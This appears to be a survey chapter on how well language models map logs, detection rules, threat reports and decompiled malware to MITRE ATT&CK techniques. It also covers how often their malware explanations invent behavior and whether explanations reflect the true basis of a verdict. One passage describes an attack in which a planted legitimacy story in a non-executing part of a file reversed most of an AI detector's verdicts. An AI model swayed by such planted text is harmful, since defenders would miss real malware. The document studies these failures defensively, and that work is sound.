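An operating system's kernel handles every request to open a file, start a program or connect to a network, so its records are among the rawest evidence available. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) recorded kernel activity during 347 tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small simulated attacks. Each test imitates one known technique, so the researchers didn't need analysts to label the results.

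The average test produced more than 62,000 log lines. The researchers' software reduced these to a graph showing the programs that ran, their commands, and which program started which. A language model then returned five candidate labels ranked by confidence. The researchers report top-5 accuracy, which they call the hit rate.

The researchers tried three prompts. The plain prompt contained the graph and instructions. The second added the number and name of every ATT&CK technique. The third instead added passages from MITRE's technique descriptions that a search had matched to the graph. The table gives hit rates in percent for five of the seven open models.

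| Model | Technique: plain | With list | With retrieval | Sub-technique: plain | With list | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8 | 63.7 | 65.4 | 31.3 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 49.2 | 56.3 | 51.0 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.8 | 46.8 | 46.6 | 16.1 | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.3 | 40.5 | 38.4 | 13.6 | 22.0 | 16.9 |

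The list was added because every model made the error of mismatching a technique's number and name. It raised the hit rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points for techniques and 7.7 for sub-techniques. This suggests that the models sometimes identified a behavior but could not supply its number, though the list may also have led them to include techniques they would otherwise have missed. Retrieval produced similar average gains of 5.5 and 8.0 points.

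Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than any of the open models, with hit rates of 90.9% for techniques and 74.8% for sub-techniques. Retrieval gave it no measurable gain, probably because it had already learned the catalog in training. Lupinacci and colleagues included the model only for comparison. They designed their system for organizations that can't send such logs to an outside company because the logs may contain passwords and reveal which defenses failed.

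The paper's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) makes it possible to estimate top-1 accuracy, which matters more for an explanation with a single label. MRR works like the score for the forum-post searches described earlier, so a right label earns 1 point in first place and 1/5 in fifth. For gpt-oss-120b with retrieval, the hit rate H is 0.666 and the MRR, averaged over all the tests, is 0.510. Let p be the share of tests in which the right label came first. The other hits each earned between 1/5 and 1/2 of a point, so

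p + (H − p)/5 ≤ MRR ≤ p + (H − p)/2

This puts p between 0.35 and 0.47. The best open model's first choice was therefore wrong more often than right.

More than half of the simulated attacks failed partway because a program was missing or the user lacked permission. This makes the test more realistic, since defenses often interrupt real attacks. Failure lowered the hit rate for technique labels by only about four points on average, but for sub-techniques the average drop was 11 points. The sub-technique hit rate of gpt-oss-120b with retrieval was 60.4% on completed attacks and 31.1% on failed ones. An explanation of a blocked attack should therefore often name only the parent technique.

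The graph was essential. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b the raw logs instead, more than half were too long for the 32,000-token limit, and the five labels included a correct technique in only 16.4% of all tests. A fuller graph that included files and network connections had a hit rate of 69.3% when it fit, slightly better than the compact graph, but it was too long in about half of the tests.

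In other ways, the test was easier than real work. The system was given the time of the attack, so it didn't have to search for it among hours of normal activity. The models' training data may also have included Atomic Red Team's commands alongside their labels. Lupinacci and colleagues masked technique numbers in the commands and used labels from ATT&CK's April 2026 version, which is newer than any of the models' training data. But many labels didn't change in that version, so memorization may still have raised some scores, including Sonnet 5's.

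### Detection rules

Many detection rules come with ATT&CK labels, which a model can copy into its explanation. The model has to supply a label itself only when the rule lacks one. Two studies tested models from 2024 or earlier on this task, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Daniel, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Labeling NIDS Rules with MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, collected 973 rules for the network intrusion detection program Snort. Each rule's web page already listed techniques. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 180 of them. Without a list of ATT&CK techniques in the prompt, no model got an F1 above 0.36. With the list and one or two worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude reached 0.62 and Gemini 0.53. Always guessing the most common technique would have scored 0.20.

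A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, beat all the language models with an F1 of 0.87. It had trained on 720 rules with labels from the same source, so it could learn the labelers' habits as well as the techniques. But it needs several examples of each technique. Only the language models could label the 73 rules whose techniques were too rare to train on, and their F1 on those rules was between 0.20 and 0.23.

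Daniel and colleagues also scored tactics, which they derived by looking up those that each technique serves. Claude's F1 rose from 0.62 for techniques to 0.69 for tactics. All of the gain came from recall, which rose from 0.61 to 0.80, because a wrong technique often serves the right tactic. Precision fell from 0.63 to 0.61, perhaps because some techniques serve several tactics and the lookup adds irrelevant ones.

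Rules for searching logs pose a different problem because they often name programs without describing what they do. Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)*, give the example of a rule that looks for soaphound.exe. A model can infer little from the name alone, but a web search shows that the program collects information from Active Directory, the Windows directory of a company's users and computers.

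One system extracts details from a rule, searches the web for them, and describes the rule in plain language. It then proposes techniques and discards the weakest matches. On 360 rules for the log-analysis product Splunk, GPT-4 Turbo alone had a recall of 0.46 and a precision of 0.31. With the full system, these rose to 0.75 and 0.52.

Most of the improvement in recall came from the web search. Without it, recall from the plain-language descriptions was only 0.54. But Splunk publishes these rules with their labels, so a search for an unusual program name could have found the answer. Wudali and colleagues used only rules that Splunk had created or changed since November 2024. This prevents a model from relying on memorized labels, but the search could still find them.

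Splunk's labels are incomplete too. One rule detects repeated account lockouts, which often mean someone is guessing passwords. Its only label is Valid Accounts (T1078), so a model that answers Brute Force (T1110) gets no credit, although Wudali and colleagues think Brute Force also fits.

### One-sentence log summaries

When language models explain alerts, they often summarize the log before labeling it, and the summary may omit the detail that determines the technique. In *LLMs in the SIEM Loop* (2025), a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, Esposito tested this arrangement on 70 Windows runs of Atomic Red Team. GPT-4o reduced each log to one sentence. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, a small model that Esposito had fine-tuned on text from threat reports, then each labeled the technique from that sentence alone.

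Mistral's micro-F1 was 0.57 on report text that it hadn't seen in training, but 0.27 on the log summaries. It also scored 0.25 on a smaller set of 70 report passages, where a passage could have several labels. GPT-4o scored 0.22 on those passages and 0.28 on the log summaries. The choice of report passages can therefore produce a drop as large as Mistral's drop on the log summaries, which isn't clear evidence of a failure to transfer from reports to logs.

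The similar F1 scores on log summaries conceal very different behavior. Each run had one right label. Combining F1 with the thesis's other error rates implies these counts:

| Model | Right technique found | Wrong labels added | Answer exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 of 70 | 169 | 2 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 18 of 70 | 45 | 17 of 70 |

GPT-4o gave about three labels per run, and in more than half of the runs one of them was right. Mistral gave about one label per run, and it was usually wrong.

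Esposito argues that the summary limits how accurate the label can be. The models labeled a sentence reliably when it specified the program, its options and the object the program changed. In the invoice.docm alert, "PowerShell added a registry entry that starts upd.exe at logon" points to T1547.001, while "PowerShell changed the system's settings" would fit many techniques. For vague sentences like the second, GPT-4o listed several possible techniques and Mistral tended to leave the technique out.

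Honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up for attackers to find, could supply more test data because almost all the commands they record come from attackers. But Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK* that automatically producing threat intelligence from honeypot logs is still at the proof-of-concept stage, mainly because too little labeled data exists.

### Threat reports

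Some of the lowest scores come from labeling threat reports, which might be expected to be easier than labeling logs because reports describe attacks in words.

Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, took 2,076 sentences from 83 reports on real intrusions. They labeled each sentence with any of 211 techniques it described, ignoring sub-techniques. About 38% of the sentences described no technique, and 40% of the rest described more than one. They tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025 in a compressed form, which may have reduced the models' accuracy.

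The best model, DeepSeek-V2.5, had a micro-F1 of 0.22. Several of the errors came from taking single words too literally. In one report, an attacker "staged a ransomware binary" on each machine, meaning the attacker copied it there. Gemma 3 27B labeled this Data Staged, which covers gathering stolen data before sending it out, instead of Ingress Tool Transfer. Another sentence was about a step that was probably meant to evade detection based on "command line execution". The annotators found no technique in it, but Llama 3.1 70B labeled it Hijack Execution Flow.

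Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of 0.32 with passages retrieved from ATT&CK's documentation. Ryan and colleagues caution that this score isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's 0.22, because both the model and the prompt differ. But Llama's best score without retrieval was 0.21, so retrieval probably accounts for most of the difference.

A single sentence sometimes gives people too little information as well. In a check on a sample of sentences, the two annotators had an average kappa of 0.68, and agreement fell below 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques they used. Some answers counted as model errors may therefore be ones another expert would have given.

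CyberThreat-Eval, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, uses articles instead of separate sentences, but the scores are similarly low.

| Model | Technique precision | Technique recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's precision on indicators but lowered its precision and recall on techniques. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak reasoning about attackers' intent, which articles often only hint at. Although the paper is from 2026, none of its models is newer than o3-mini, which came out in January 2025.

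### Finding behaviors before labeling them

A model that reads a whole report and lists its techniques in one pass has to do two jobs at once. It must notice every relevant action, and it must match each action to the right catalog entry. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTPRINT*, split these jobs into four steps:

1. A language model breaks the report into single behaviors, keeping details such as file names, commands and registry paths.
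2. An ordinary program finds the sentences in the report that best match each behavior.
3. The language model proposes several techniques for each behavior, using only those sentences.
4. The model compares each proposed technique with the sentences and with MITRE's definition, and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. The system discards proposals below 0.7.

The test used 150 full reports, with labels at the parent-technique level. The table gives percentages, and F1 is an average over reports.

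| Method, all with GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 63.0 | 52.8 | 44.2 |
| Single pass with step-by-step reasoning | 69.9 | 50.7 | 58.0 |
| Four-step system | 82.2 | 95.5 | 87.4 |

Step-by-step reasoning in a single pass didn't help GPT-4o find more techniques, but breaking the report into behaviors did. Without that step, the four-step system's recall fell from 95.5% to 76.3%. Removing the final check against MITRE's definitions cut its precision from 82.2% to 55.6%.

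The 87.4% is probably optimistic. Cheng and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff of 0.7 because it gave GPT-4o the best F1 on these same 150 reports. With the same settings, F1 was 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2, 67% for Qwen 3 235B, 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 58% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its large lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably comes from settings that suit it. The single-pass scores cover only GPT-4o, so it isn't clear how much the extra steps help newer models.

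A security team can use the cutoff to choose which errors to accept. With GPT-4o, a cutoff above 0.75 gave precision above 90% and recall above 75%. That setting would suit alert explanations, where a wrong label can mislead an analyst.

### Comparing the results

The table collects the main measurements.

| Input and source | Models | Label level | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox reports (Vasan and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.2 | Technique | F1 | 0.71–0.72 |
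| Linux kernel records (Lupinacci and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5 | Technique | Hit rate, five guesses | 91% |
| Linux kernel records (Lupinacci and colleagues) | Seven open models | Technique | Hit rate, five guesses | 30–67% |
| Snort rules (Daniel and colleagues) | Three models from 2024 or earlier, best prompts | Technique | Micro-F1 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Snort rules (Daniel and colleagues) | Same three models | Tactic | Micro-F1 | 0.57–0.69 |
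| Splunk rules (Wudali and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo with web search | Technique or sub-technique | Recall; precision | 0.75; 0.52 |
| Log summaries (Esposito) | GPT-4o, Mistral 7B | Technique or sub-technique | Micro-F1 | 0.28; 0.27 |
| Report sentences (Ryan and colleagues) | Seven open models, no retrieval | Technique | Best micro-F1 | 0.22 |
| Articles (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4o, o3-mini, two fine-tuned models | Technique | Precision; recall | 0.18–0.35; 0.14–0.23 |
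| Full reports (Cheng and colleagues) | GPT-4o, single pass | Technique | F1, averaged over reports | 0.44–0.58 |
| Full reports (Cheng and colleagues) | Six models, four-step system | Technique | F1, averaged over reports | 0.58–0.87 |

Rows from different studies can't be ranked against each other. For example, gpt-oss-120b had a hit rate of up to 67% on kernel records, where it had five guesses at a single technique and no penalty for wrong ones. Its F1 was at most 0.20 on report sentences, but there it had to find every technique and every wrong label lowered its score, so the two scores don't show that it reads logs better than English.

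The same model can score very differently on different sets of reports, even with the same prompt and metric. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning scored 58% on Cheng and colleagues' 150 reports but 13% on their corrected version of TRAM, an older benchmark.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. In the Snort study, tactics were easier to identify than techniques, partly because they are easier to guess. Always guessing the most common answer gave an F1 of 0.20 for techniques and 0.29 for tactics, a bigger increase than any of the three models showed with its best prompt. There are fewer tactics to choose from, so a lucky guess is more likely and a correct answer gives the analyst less information.

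The evidence that text is easier to label than telemetry is weaker, because no study here gave the same models both a log and a full written account of the same attack. Making the input clearer does help consistently. Plain-language descriptions and background information improved the labels for Splunk rules, and the compact graph made the kernel records short enough for the models to read. A well-organized log may be easier to label than a report that mentions the attacker's actions only in passing.

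The age of the models probably matters more. Most of the scores below 0.4 come from models released in 2024 or early 2025. The 2026 models did much better on sandbox reports, even though raw evidence should be harder. The six newer models compared earlier on CTI-REALM also all scored above 0.6 F1 on their final labels. The sandbox results, in which 28% to 41% of each model's labels were wrong, are probably the best guide to alert explanations written today.

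## Imagined behavior in explanations of malware code

Sandbox reports and system logs record what a program did, but a model that explains a file from its code has to infer what the program would do. It can get every name and number right and still describe behavior that never happens.

### What the model receives

Programmers give functions and variables meaningful names, but finished malware rarely contains them. A decompiler such as Ghidra can reconstruct approximate C code from the machine code, but it can't recover the names. A function that its author called load_settings might appear as sub_401200, a label based on its memory address.

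Decompiled code is usually too long for a prompt, so the model gets only a selection. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) describe software that writes a digest of at most 1,024 tokens. The digest covers the file's sections, signs of compressed or encrypted code, imports of sensitive system functions, text strings, and capabilities that a rule-based tool detected. The software can add up to 16 decompiled functions, and it gives priority to those that contain a detected capability, call sensitive system functions or are near the program's starting point.

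This selection favors suspicious code and leaves out much of the ordinary code that might explain it. Imports and strings are weak evidence. An import shows that a program can call a system function, but not whether it ever does, and the program's author can put anything in the strings. Basciano and colleagues cite an experiment that planted a story about the program's legitimacy in a part of the file that never runs. The story reversed 30 of 35 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

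### One function, three false claims

Suppose a model receives this invented function:

```
void sub_401200(char *a1)
{
    v1 = fopen(a1, "r+b");
    n = fread(v2, 1, 4096, v1);
    for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
        v2[i] = v2[i] ^ 0x5A;
    rewind(v1);
    fwrite(v2, 1, n, v1);
    fclose(v1);
}
```

The function reads up to 4,096 bytes from the start of a file, combines each byte with 0x5A using exclusive or (XOR), and writes the result back. The program also imports InternetOpenUrlA, a Windows function that opens a web address. The model's explanation reads: "This ransomware encrypts the user's documents, sends the key to its operator and deletes the backups."

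Whether the function encrypts documents depends on its caller, which supplies the file name. XOR with the same value twice restores the original byte, so the function can scramble a file or unscramble it. If the caller goes through every file in the Documents folder, the model may well be right. But suppose this is the only caller:

```
void sub_401400()
{
    sub_401200("settings.dat");
    sub_4012C0("settings.dat");
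    sub_401200("settings.dat");
}
```

If sub_4012C0 reads the settings, the program is only unscrambling its own settings file, reading it and scrambling it again.

The claim that the program sends the key comes from its import of InternetOpenUrlA. If the only code that calls this function is leftover library code that nothing in the program calls, the program never opens a web address. Even if it did, the import wouldn't show what it sent.

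The claim about backups has no basis in the prompt at all. Ransomware often deletes backups, so the model filled in a familiar habit.

All three are unsupported claims, and checking identifiers would catch none of them, because every function in the explanation's evidence exists.

Researchers have seen similar mistakes in real output. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that models often applied the label "Payload Dropper" to scripts that download safe programs, because the scripts contained a network command. *LCC-LLM* (2026) prints a fine-tuned model's reasoning about code that uses VirtualAlloc, which reserves memory, and CreateRemoteThread, which starts a thread in another program. The reasoning suggests that the memory might hold stolen data and includes the words "I remember reading that this is a common technique used in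 banking trojans".

In *MARS*, Choi (2026) warned models in the prompt that networking functions can support a claim about what a program is able to do, but don't establish that it communicated with anything. Choi used the models' claims to compute verdicts and had no experts check whether the claims were true, so it isn't clear how well the warning worked.

### Early studies of WannaCry and Babuk

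Early researchers paid more attention to what models found than to what they made up. In *Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 about 11,000 lines of decompiled code from WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. The model identified that the program tested network port 445, created a service called mssecsvc2.0 and tried to open a strange web address. It described the service as meant to look legitimate, but according to Microsoft's analysis, the service exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing. It concluded vaguely that the program might be a server or a service manager. Fang and colleagues discuss such errors but don't count them.

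Fujii and Yamagishi (2024), in *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM*, tested GPT-4 on ransomware derived from the leaked code of the Babuk family. A published analysis described 11 things the ransomware does. GPT-4's explanations covered up to 10 of them when it read decompiled code, but at most three when it read assembly, the raw list of processor instructions.

These figures measure recall, so an invented behavior would not have lowered them. The researchers looked for hallucinations separately and found none. But one of the six analysts who used the explanations said that the explanations "forcefully linked unrelated items to malware behavior". GPT-4 may have done this because it was prompted to act as a malware analyst and focus on the suspicious parts.

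### MalEval's four tasks

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, measured omissions and inventions. Their benchmark, MalEval, contains 230 malicious Android apps and 25 harmless ones. The ground truth comes from 62 reports by analysts at security companies. These reports cover all the malicious apps because related apps can share a report. GPT-5 converted the reports into a standard format, and four researchers corrected its mistakes.

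The apps contain about 3.8 million functions, but only 17% are reachable from a point where Android can start running the app, according to the researchers' static analysis. The model under test summarizes each reachable function, taking into account the functions that call it and those it calls, and scores how sensitive the function is. The same model then writes a report on the app from up to 300 of the highest-scoring summaries, so a behavior it imagines in a summary can become evidence in the report.

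Each piece of evidence has three parts: an action, an asset and a target. For example, (SEND, CALL_LOGS, C2_SERVER) means that the app sends call logs to a server the attacker controls. MalEval divides the work into four tasks:

1. Function prioritization tests whether the model relies on the most important functions. The researchers replace the most sensitive tenth of the summaries with less sensitive ones and measure how far the evidence score falls.
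2. Evidence attribution tests whether the model's evidence matches the analysts' and whether the functions it cites support it.
3. Behavioral synthesis tests whether the model combines the evidence into the right behaviors, such as stealing bank details.
4. Sample discrimination tests whether the model clears harmless apps, keeps malicious ones and names the right type of malware.

The table gives results for all four tasks. The first column of figures is a drop in percentage points, and the others are percentages.

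| Model | Drop without top functions | Evidence F1 | Cited functions exist | Functions support evidence | Behavior F1 | Harmless apps cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 6.9 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 6.9 | 12.4 | 92.6 | 77.5 | 49.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 54.7 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.5 | 26.6 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
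| GPT-4o mini | 5.9 | 19.1 | 77.7 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 | 92.1 | 67.0 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.3 | 30.0 | 89.3 | 86.6 | 60.5 | 88.0 |

The two middle columns measure hallucination. One is based on whether the functions a model cites were in its input, and every model cited some that weren't. The other is based on three model judges' decisions about whether the cited functions support the evidence. The researchers compared the judges' ratings of overall report quality with their own reading, but they report no such comparison for these decisions.

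Citing real functions doesn't make a claim right. Qwen2.5-Coder was the best at it, yet it had the second-lowest evidence F1.

Not all of the low evidence scores reflect invented behavior. Some of the behavior in the analysts' reports may not be visible in the code, since 41 of the malicious apps hide their main code by packing it. A report may also describe a whole malware family, and a particular app may behave differently.

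The scoring is lenient about the target, which never affects the result. A match on the action earns 0.6, a match on the asset 0.3 and a match on the target 0.1, and the evidence counts as correct at 0.8 or above. Getting the action and asset right earns 0.9, while missing either leaves at most 0.7. A model can therefore get full credit for saying that an app sent the user's contacts to an attacker's server when the app actually sent them to an advertising network.

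Zheng and colleagues then removed the links between functions, so that each summary described a function in isolation. Evidence F1 fell for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the most, dropping from 29.95% to 22.45%, a relative decline of 25%. DeepSeek-R1's evidence F1 declined by only 5% in relative terms, but its score for citing functions that exist fell from 90.5% to 75.4%. That score fell by three percentage points or less for Claude and Gemini, and rose slightly for Qwen3. Every model also cleared fewer harmless apps.

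The researchers also sorted the failures in 350 reports by type. Only 2.6% were "unsupported extrapolation", in which a model infers malicious behavior from weak signs. This figure may understate how often models imagine behavior, because the sample contained only malicious apps and the researchers counted each report only once, under the earliest stage at which it went wrong. A report that overlooked the decisive evidence and then invented something would count as an oversight.

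Results for the harmless apps suggest that imagined behavior is more common than that. Six of the seven models cleared at most 60% of them. In one report on a harmless app, a model mistook WorkManager, Android's standard scheduler for background jobs, for a channel for an attacker's commands. It also treated foreground services as evidence of hidden activity, although these normally show the user a notification.

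With only 25 harmless apps, the clearance rates are rough, and none of the models is newer than mid-2025.

### Checking one technique at a time

*Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TTPDetect, a system for finding the ATT&CK techniques that a program's code implements. Its model fetches neighboring functions as needed, whereas MalEval supplies them in advance.

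The researchers show why asking for all of a function's techniques at once doesn't work well. Security software often monitors other programs through hooks, which are small changes it makes to system libraries. One function in a piece of Windows malware removes these hooks, so the right label is Impair Defenses (T1562 in the version of ATT&CK they used). They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to list the function's techniques, and it gave this label and four wrong ones, a precision of 0.2. One wrong label was for using hooks to steal credentials, and another was Indicator Removal (T1070), which covers destroying evidence such as log entries.

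The four-step system for threat reports separated proposing techniques from checking them, but that separation alone isn't enough here. When the researchers gave Claude the definition of T1070 and asked only whether the function fit it, Claude still said yes, because the function removes something and Claude treated that as close enough to the definition.

Claude also cited the function's name, unhookModuleExports, as strong evidence of what the function did. The malware had no function names, so a language model had made this one up from the code. The guess was right, but a wrong one would have influenced the answer in the same way.

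TTPDetect works in four steps:

1. A language model names and summarizes every function, starting with those that don't call any others.
2. A search finds the functions most similar to each technique's description. Separately, a language model lists the techniques that each function might plausibly implement. Only pairs of functions and techniques that pass both filters continue, which cuts the number of pairs by 86% compared with the search alone.
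3. For each remaining pair, an agent reads the function and retrieves the code of its callers and the functions it calls, until it has enough context.
4. The agent decides whether that one technique is present. It follows a guideline that lists what the technique requires, which signs are misleading and how it differs from similar techniques.

The agent inspected a function called by the hook-removal function and found that it restores the original instructions in the system libraries. It also found that a function that calls the hook-removal function injects code into another program. The guideline for T1070 requires the removal of forensic traces, so the agent rejected that label.

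Context also helps a model recognize behavior it would otherwise miss. Another function in the dataset collects browser cookies and saves them to a file. A model given only this function labeled it as not Data Staged, the technique of gathering data before sending it out. Its explanation was that nothing showed the file would leave the machine.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system on malware whose source code had leaked, so they could read the original code and label its functions. The test covered 181 functions and 14 techniques, which makes 2,534 yes-or-no decisions. The table gives percentages averaged over the techniques.

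| Method, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 72.3 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Basic prompt with generated names and summaries | 82.9 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| TTPDetect without retrieved context | 85.4 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| TTPDetect without guidelines | 77.8 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| TTPDetect | 93.3 | 93.8 | 92.6 |

Removing the context mainly lowered recall, so the model missed more techniques, while removing the guidelines mainly lowered precision, so a larger share of the techniques it reported were imagined.

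Precision was lowest for Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547), at 62.5%. The system gave this label to functions that create a scheduled task to run at logon, which belong under Scheduled Task/Job (T1053). This is the reverse of the error in the invoice.docm alert, where the model labeled a registry entry as a scheduled task.

The results also depend on the model. With GPT-4.1, precision was 89.5% and recall 77.9%. With GPT-4o, they were 76.4% and 74.5%.

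On eight complete malware programs, TTPDetect reported 95 techniques, and the researchers confirmed 83 of them by hand (87%), which leaves an average of 1.5 wrong techniques per program. The number it missed is much less certain, because only two of the programs came with analysts' reports. Those reports contained seven relevant techniques in total, and TTPDetect found six of them.

### AsmRAG's audit of 2,148 claims

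*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) reports much lower rates of invention, but for explanations with a narrower subject. The system compares the functions in a suspicious file with a library of functions from known malware and harmless software. After assigning the file to a malware family, it picks the function most typical of that family and finds the closest match in known malware. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, then explains what the two functions have in common.

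Karbab audited 500 of these explanations, all of malicious files. They contained 2,148 atomic claims, such as "uses XOR to decrypt strings". A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, received each claim with the assembly code of both functions and placed it in one of three categories:

- A supported claim is visible in the suspicious function and present in the known one.
- A partly supported claim holds for the known function, but the suspicious one gives only weak evidence for it.
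- An unsupported claim can't be verified from either function.

| Type of claim | Claims | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, such as constants and loops | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Structural, such as patterns of system calls | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioral, such as a role in the attack | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| All claims, as published | 2,148 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

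The three rows actually average to 92.1%, 5.6% and 2.3%, a small discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.

The overall rate of unsupported claims is low largely because half of all the claims are mechanical, and those were less often unsupported. Among behavioral claims, which make up most of an alert explanation, 7.3% were unsupported. Typically, a model named a specific protocol for contacting the attacker's server when the code didn't show which one the malware used.

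The partly supported claims are true of known malware but hard to find in the file under investigation, so the model may have filled in some of them from behavior typical of the malware family. An analyst who wants to know what this file does should probably treat them as doubtful.

Giving the judge the assembly makes its job much easier, because it can look for the value 0x5A or a loop instead of guessing whether a claim sounds plausible. The judge labeled every claim three times, and its labels were highly consistent, but that doesn't show they were correct.

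To test its accuracy, an experienced reverse engineer labeled 200 of the claims independently. The engineer and the judge disagreed on 19 of them, and 16 of these disagreements involved the partly supported category. Karbab reports a kappa of 0.81, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. If the 200 claims had the same mix of labels as the full set, two raters would agree by chance about 83.5% of the time, since most claims are supported. They actually agreed 90.5% of the time, so

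kappa = (0.905 − 0.835) / (1 − 0.835) ≈ 0.42

Kappa would reach only about 0.6 even if all the disagreements ran in the direction most favorable to it. The sample may have contained a larger share of doubtful claims than the full set, but Karbab describes it as a random sample drawn in proportion to the three types of claim. It should have contained only about five unsupported claims, too few to show how reliably the judge detects them.

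A separate check used a script instead of a judge. For 120 explanations of programs with available source code, the script searched the code for each algorithm or constant the explanation named. It failed to find 11 of 527, or 2.1%. Most of these names were too specific, such as "CRC-32" for a custom checksum. The similar rate is reassuring about named details, but a text search can't test claims about a function's role in an attack.

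Neither check covers the program as a whole. The judge is given two functions, so it can't determine whether the suspicious program calls the function in question, or with what data. An explanation also isn't penalized for leaving out the rest of the program. The eight complete programs in the TTPDetect test had between 103 and 797 functions each, so a single function is less than 1% of the functions in any of them.

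If AsmRAG had picked sub_401200 from the settings.dat example, the claim that this function applies XOR with 0x5A to the start of a file could pass the audit. An analyst would still need to see sub_401400 to learn that the file contains the program's own settings.

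## Whether an explanation reflects the evidence behind the verdict

The claims in an explanation can all match the code or the log even if none of them influenced the verdict. For example, the audit of AsmRAG's explanations tested whether the code supported each claim, but not whether the claimed behavior led the system to flag the file.

### True reasons and actual reasons

Consider the harmless scheduled task from AuditBench that ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat. Suppose a model judged it malicious because of that name, and compare two explanations:

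- "The task deletes security logs." This is incorrect, but it is faithful if that belief produced the verdict. An analyst can open the file, see that it does no such thing and dismiss the alert.
- "The task runs a batch file on a schedule." This is correct but unfaithful. An analyst can confirm it and still have no idea what the model got wrong.

An explanation can be wrong about the code and still be faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reason for its verdict. *Beyond True or False* (2026) describes a report in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a C function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to sprintf. The flaw was actually in a call to strncpy, which the report described as good practice. A developer who followed the report would probably fix the wrong line. But the model may have flagged the function because of sprintf, in which case its explanation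 was faithful. To find out, someone would have to remove the sprintf call and ask the model for a new verdict.

Expert approval doesn't show that an explanation reflects the evidence behind the verdict either. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls an explanation plausible if people agree with it, and points out that this doesn't establish whether the model relied on it.

### Explaining another detector's verdict

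Suppose two companies record the same four events from the invoice.docm alert. One company's rule fires on the registry entry, while the other's fires when Word starts PowerShell. Each company gives a language model the log and the fact that an alert fired, but not the rule. The two prompts are identical, so the model has the same probability p of naming the registry entry in both cases. If it names one reason, it is right with probability p at the first company and at most 1 − p at the second, so its average accuracy is at most 50%. A better model can't beat this limit, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to identify the reason. The models in the eX-NIDS test also lacked that information.

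Even with a summary of the detector's evidence, a language model may attribute an alert to a different cause than the detector did. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested this on simulated industrial equipment. Conventional detectors attributed each unusual reading to a change in the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, or left the cause undetermined. The detectors were right in 90% of 260 incidents. Four small and medium-sized open models received the detectors' evidence but not their decisions, and chose the same cause as the detectors only 50% to 62% of the time.

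When the prompt included the detectors' decision, the models repeated it. The detectors had been wrong in 26 incidents, and every explanation of these that passed Klymenko's automatic checks gave the detectors' wrong cause. Repeating the decision is appropriate when the model's task is only to explain it, but it means the explanation is not an independent check on the decision.

If the detector is a written rule, the prompt can include the rule. For a detector that learned from data, the nearest equivalent is a set of attributions, which are estimates of how much each input contributed to the verdict. *ExAI5G* (2026) gave four language models the attributions for an intrusion detector's verdicts. Three of them scored between 0.91 and 0.99 out of 1 for describing the attributions faithfully, though on only 20 cases.

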